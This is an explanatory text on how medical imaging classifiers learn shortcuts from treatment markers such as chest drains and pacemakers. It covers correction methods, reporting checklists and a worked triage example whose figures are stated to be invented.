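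To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of more interpretable features. They kept the 120 features that best separated films with and without pneumothorax. Claude Opus 5.5 viewed five films for each feature, with the relevant areas highlighted, and scored how far the feature was from real evidence of pneumothorax. The team then trained the classifier to rely less on the features with high scores. In several versions, its worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0% reached with balanced data.

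The team tried two prompts. In the first, they told the agent that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and listed drains, catheters, ECG electrodes and pacemakers among the cues that "would let a model cheat". In the second, they didn't mention drains, but they defined a spurious cue as something that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax and gave medical devices as an example. With this second prompt, the agent scored one drain feature 9 out of 10 for being spurious.

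The score shows that the agent can recognise a drain and follow a definition. It is not independent evidence that a classifier is wrong to use drains, because the researchers had already decided that. Working through the checks requires knowing who would use the classifier, when it would run, and how often drains appeared in patients with and without disease at other hospitals. The agent had none of this information.

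Using worst-group accuracy as the score relies on the same assumption. It gives the most weight to whichever group the classifier handles worst, even if that group has few patients. This suits a program meant to find untreated patients, but it is a poor measure for someone searching an archive where most patients with a pneumothorax have a drain. The test was also small, with 25 patients in each group, so 56.0% is 14 patients and each additional correct answer adds 4 percentage points.

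This doesn't undermine the paper's main purpose, which was to test whether developers can make a model follow a rule about what it relies on. But if a hospital reuses such a prompt as a general audit, its blanket list of devices will sometimes be wrong. For example, passing a pacemaker's wires into the heart can puncture the lung, so a newly fitted pacemaker is a good reason to look for a pneumothorax.

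### The markers compared

The table gives a verdict for each marker and target condition. The stability entries for the pacemaker, the pen mark and the ECG leads are judgements based on how staff use these markers, since none of these studies counted them at several hospitals.

| Marker | Target condition | Does the treatment end the disease? | Stability across sites | What it tells the user | Verdict by use |
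|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Air around the lung now | Usually, and the tube may outlast the air | Low, because drainage policies differ | Little to the treating doctor, more to someone who does not know the patient | Valid for an archive search for past cases; shortcut for finding missed cases |
| Pacemaker | Heart failure | No, both usually last | Probably moderate | A long-standing heart problem, usually already known | Valid for identifying patients with heart failure; weak for explaining today's symptoms |
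| Pen mark | Melanoma | Not a treatment | Low, because biopsy habits differ | That a colleague was suspicious; nothing new to whoever drew it | Shortcut for deciding on referral or biopsy; mostly harmless for judging the depth of known melanomas |
| Calipers | Location of a nodule | Not a treatment | High where staff measure every nodule | Nothing new to whoever placed them | Shortcut for finding nodules; valid for cropping around a nodule already found |
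| Calipers | Whether an ovarian tumour is malignant | Not a treatment | Depends on whether staff measure every tumour | Almost nothing if they do | Harmless where calipers are equally common on benign and malignant tumours |
| ECG leads | Abnormal chest film | Not a treatment | Low, because monitoring policies differ | That staff are monitoring the patient | Shortcut for sorting unread films; usable for local bed forecasts |

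## Choosing what to do with the marker

A verdict such as "shortcut for sorting unread films" rules out one use of a marker, but the hospital or developer still has to decide what to do about the marker. There are five main choices, which can be combined.

### Keep the marker and limit the use

The simplest choice is to leave the model unchanged and use it only where the marker is valid evidence. Correcting for chest drains would make a model less accurate for a research office searching an archive for past pneumothoraces. Correcting for signs such as ECG leads would also make a hospital's forecasts of its own bed use less accurate.

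A written limit does not stop anyone from using the model outside it. A model that a hospital bought for its archive can end up on the emergency worklist, so the limit works best when software enforces it, for example by sending the model only the first film after arrival. The limit also needs to be specific, like the user guidance written by the coding agent that retrained the pneumothorax classifier of Zhao and colleagues. The guidance recommends the model for rapid triage, and for routine films after procedures that can puncture the lung, "before any chest drain is inserted". It excludes children, patients who already have a drain, and decisions about drainage.

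### Leave treated patients out

Excluding drained patients from the test set makes the published result more accurate but doesn't change who gets a score, as excluding them from the intended population would.

Developers should remove drained patients from both the diseased and the healthy groups in the test set, as Seah and colleagues did. This discards a lot of data. In the Munich test by Rueckel and colleagues, where most pneumothorax films showed a drain, the margin of error around the best algorithm's AUROC was about twice as wide for the undrained films as for the drained ones.

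The remaining patients may also be unusual, because doctors often leave small pneumothoraces undrained. The Munich counts show little sign of this, with 41% of undrained pneumothoraces and 40% of drained ones under 1 cm wide, but the drains had probably already shrunk some of the larger ones.

A hospital that excludes patients with drains from the model's intended population has to know who has a drain when the model runs. It also needs another way to monitor those patients, since drains can block or slip.

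### Remove the marker's influence on the score

Retraining is one way to do this. Zhao and colleagues' agent trained a separate drain detector, balanced the training films across the four combinations of drain and disease, and penalised the network when its internal features showed whether a drain was present.

Another way is to leave the network alone and adjust its scores. Kina and Petersen recalibrate patients with and without drains separately, so that both groups' scores assume the same frequency of disease. The underlying formula is:

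new score = a × r / (a × r + b × (1 − r)), where a = π\* / π and b = (1 − π\*) / (1 − π)

Here r is the model's original score, π is the share of people in the patient's own group (drain or no drain) who have the disease, and π\* is the reference frequency for everyone.

At the invented hospital A, a thin rim of air raised an undrained patient's probability of pneumothorax from 2.3% to 32%. If the sign is equally strong evidence in drained patients, it raises their probability from 64% to 97%. With π\* set to 10%, patients with the sign get 69% whether or not they have a drain. A program that detects only drains would then give every patient 10%, because it has no other evidence.

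The best estimates of the probability of disease are still 97% and 32%. The corrected score of 69% reflects only what the rest of the film shows, so a doctor who knows whether there is a drain has to add that information.

This correction also can't make the model better at reading lungs, because it doesn't change how the films rank within each group. The AUROC among undrained patients therefore stays the same. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 that Kina and Petersen reported comes entirely from comparisons between drained and undrained patients. If a model scores only undrained patients, the correction does no more than lowering the alarm threshold would.

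Retraining can do more. In Zhao and colleagues' study, it raised AUROC on films without drains from 0.817 to 0.861 in one public collection and from 0.873 to 0.963 in another.

As with Kina and Petersen's DenseNet, the correction worsens performance where the drain would have helped. For the medical encoder MedImageInsight, recalibration raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.89 on films where drain and disease did not match, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.73 where they did. The corrected model did better where the drain was misleading than where it was helpful, which suggests that the correction overshot. The method also needs every patient's drain status at run time, which may mean running a drain detector on each film.

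### Give the context as a separate input

Developers can also put what staff know in labelled fields beside the film, so that users can see and correct it. These fields can include information that the film doesn't show, such as when and why a doctor inserted the drain.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021), in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, built a model to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure, using the health record as explicit context for the X-ray. Physicians reviewed the charts of 1,618 patients in Michigan and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a long-term narrowing of the airways) had caused the failure. The model combined a network's features from the X-ray with 326 yes-or-no features from the record, covering vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. The team compared it with models that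 used only the X-ray or only the record, and tested all three on 1,774 patients in Boston.

| Cause and site | AUROC, film only | AUROC, record only | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Michigan | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Heart failure, Michigan | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| COPD, Michigan | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Pneumonia, Boston | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Heart failure, Boston | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
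| COPD, Boston | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The record clearly helped with COPD at both sites. For pneumonia and heart failure, the gain over the film alone shrank to 0.01 in Boston. The Michigan gain for heart failure is also uncertain, because the combined model beat both of the others in only one of five random splits of the data. On the patients whom at least three physicians had reviewed, the combined model's average AUROC was 0.84, versus 0.79 for a randomly chosen physician, but the ranges overlapped.

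The team left out medications so that the model could not learn what clinicians had done, but other inputs still reflected treatment. Two of the most influential record inputs were tidal volume and plateau pressure, which staff measure in patients on a ventilator. On the films, the model focused on pacemakers when it predicted heart failure. The Boston labels also depended on treatment, because a patient counted as having heart failure only if the records showed both a diagnosis code and diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid.

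The timing also limits how staff could use the model. For patients whose respiratory failure began within a day of admission, the team used data from the first 24 hours, and doctors would normally have started treatment by then.

Adding a "drain: yes" field therefore does not stop a network from also detecting the tube on the film. The developer would also have to remove the drain's influence from the film's part of the score, or the drain would count twice. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians might notice when a model relies on a shortcut and discount its output. This seems optimistic, because the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues tested did not allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

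### Show an image-only score beside a context-based one

A hospital could show both scores. The undrained patient at hospital A with a rim of air would have an image-only score of 69% and a context-based score of 32%. A doctor could then see that the film is suspicious and that the lack of a drain lowers the estimate. But the doctor might treat the scores as independent opinions, although both use the same film.

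It may be safer to use the two scores to decide which patients need a second look. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues make a similar proposal, to compare a model of clinicians' actions with one that reads the image. In their lung scan example, where the image model predicts the higher risk, the doctor may have seen a dense spot, thought it was in an airway when it was in an artery, and so missed a clot. A review could correct the diagnosis if the doctor was wrong, or give developers a case for improving the model if the model was.

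For pneumothorax, the model of clinicians' actions could simply check whether the patient has a drain. At hospital A, the hypothetical lung reader flagged 65 undrained patients, 15 of whom had a pneumothorax, so those 65 films might be worth reviewing. If a patient has a drain but the lung reader finds no pneumothorax, the lung may have re-expanded, the drain may be there for fluid, or the lung reader may have missed the pneumothorax.

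Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did not test the proposal, so nobody knows how often such reviews would find an error. The proposal also depends on an image model that does not use the drain. If the model relies on the drain, its diagnosis will match the doctors' for every drained patient, and the comparison will reveal no errors.

### What to document

Whatever a team chooses, it should record the target condition, the prediction time, the share of patients with the marker, the results with and without the marker, the marker-only baseline, and the sites whose treatment policy the data reflect. The share matters because a model's measured performance can rise with it, as CheXNet's did in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*.

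Two standard checklists cover part of this. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that prediction studies should report. Item 3b covers the model's purpose and intended users, and item 9b covers the definition of all predictors, "including how and when they were measured". Item 6c is the closest to the drain problem. It covers details of "any treatments received, and how they were handled", but only "if relevant".

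A developer could follow item 9b for an image model by writing "frontal chest film, taken on arrival", without mentioning drains. The team should therefore list each visible marker as a separate predictor. Item 23a covers results for key subgroups, but its only example is sociodemographic groups. Authors need to report differences between sites only if they examined them. No item covers the marker-only baseline.

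TRIPOD+AI is for reporting, not for judging quality. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for that. Question 2.4 is whether the predictors were "available at the time the model was intended to be used". A drain passes this question for the same reason it passes the no-time-machine rule. Question 2.3 is whether predictor assessments were "made without knowledge of outcome data". A drain arguably fails this one, because a doctor usually inserts it after finding the pneumothorax.

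The most useful part of PROBAST+AI for this problem is its separate rating for applicability, which covers whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the assessor's intended use. A study can have a low risk of bias and still raise high concern about applicability. Both ratings would be fair for a well-conducted test of a drain-reliant model that a hospital wants to use for its emergency queue.

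### A worked case: unread emergency films

Suppose an emergency department wants software to move films with a suspected pneumothorax to the top of the reading queue. The benefit could be large if the department has a backlog, but would be small if it already reads its films within minutes. Rueckel and colleagues found that reports took an average of 1 hour 30 minutes for films with a pneumothorax and 1 hour 40 minutes for those without, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read a film.

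The department tests a vendor's model on 2,000 consecutive unread films. Radiologists label the films for air, and other staff label them for drains. All the figures for this department are invented.

| What to document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target condition | Air at least 5 mm wide on this film, in an adult with no drain on that side |
| Prediction time | When the film reaches the queue |
| Share with a drain | 10 of 50 films with a pneumothorax, 10 of 1,950 without |
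| Results with and without a drain | Flags 18 of 20 films with a drain; finds 22 of the 40 undrained pneumothoraces |
| Marker-only baseline (AUROC) | 0.60 for any pneumothorax, 0.49 for the target condition |
| Treatment policy in the data | Vendor's training films: wards of two hospitals that drain most pneumothoraces. Test films: this department |

The baseline of 0.49 means a program that looks only for drains would be useless for this target condition. The vendor's model does better, but it misses nearly half of the undrained cases.

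The department has two options, which it can combine. It can retrain the model to ignore drains, and it can withhold alerts on films that show a drain. Keeping the marker and limiting the model's use would not work, because the drain is a shortcut in this use. A separate context field or a second score would not help either, because the software orders the queue before anyone looks at a film.

The department sets each model's threshold so that the model flags 5% (97) of the healthy undrained films. The retrained model finds 31 of the 40 undrained pneumothoraces and flags 9 of the 20 films with a drain. As in the earlier net benefit example, each unhelpful alert subtracts one ninth of what a correct alert adds. The department first assumes that alerts on drained patients help nobody.

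| Set-up | Correct alerts | Unhelpful alerts | Net benefit, in correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all films | 22 | 115 | 9.2 |
| Original model, no alerts on drained patients | 22 | 97 | 11.2 |
| Retrained model, all films | 31 | 106 | 19.2 |
| Retrained model, no alerts on drained patients | 31 | 97 | 20.2 |

The department therefore chooses the retrained model and withholds alerts on drained patients. Retraining accounts for most of the gain. With only 40 cases, the retrained model's true detection rate could plausibly be between 62% and 88%, so the department should keep measuring it after installing the software.

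The department would also need a stricter threshold than the default, even though Zhao and colleagues' guidance recommends the model for emergency triage. The guidance reports a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 85% on drain-free films at the default threshold. At those rates, this department would get about 27 correct alerts and 291 false ones, for a net benefit of about −5.

The benefit of withholding alerts equals only 1.0 correct alert, so small problems can cancel it. For example, a drain detector that mistakes other tubes for drains will silence some correct alerts. The benefit disappears when the detector falsely finds drains on about 5% of undrained films, and above that rate the department should let the alerts through.

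A single patient could also reverse the decision to withhold alerts. Suppose staff review the nine drained patients whom the retrained model flagged and find that one had a blocked drain that nobody had noticed. Leaving the alerts on would then have produced one correct alert and eight unhelpful ones. Together, the eight do eight ninths as much harm as one correct alert does good, so leaving the alerts on would have been slightly better than withholding them. The alerts are worth keeping if more than 10% of them are useful. One case in nine is weak evidence, so the department should review more drained patients before changing the policy. If the result holds, it should also rewrite the target condition to include patients whose drains have failed.

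The same patient would not justify the original model's alerts on drained films, because the model flagged 18 of these films and only one of those alerts would be useful.
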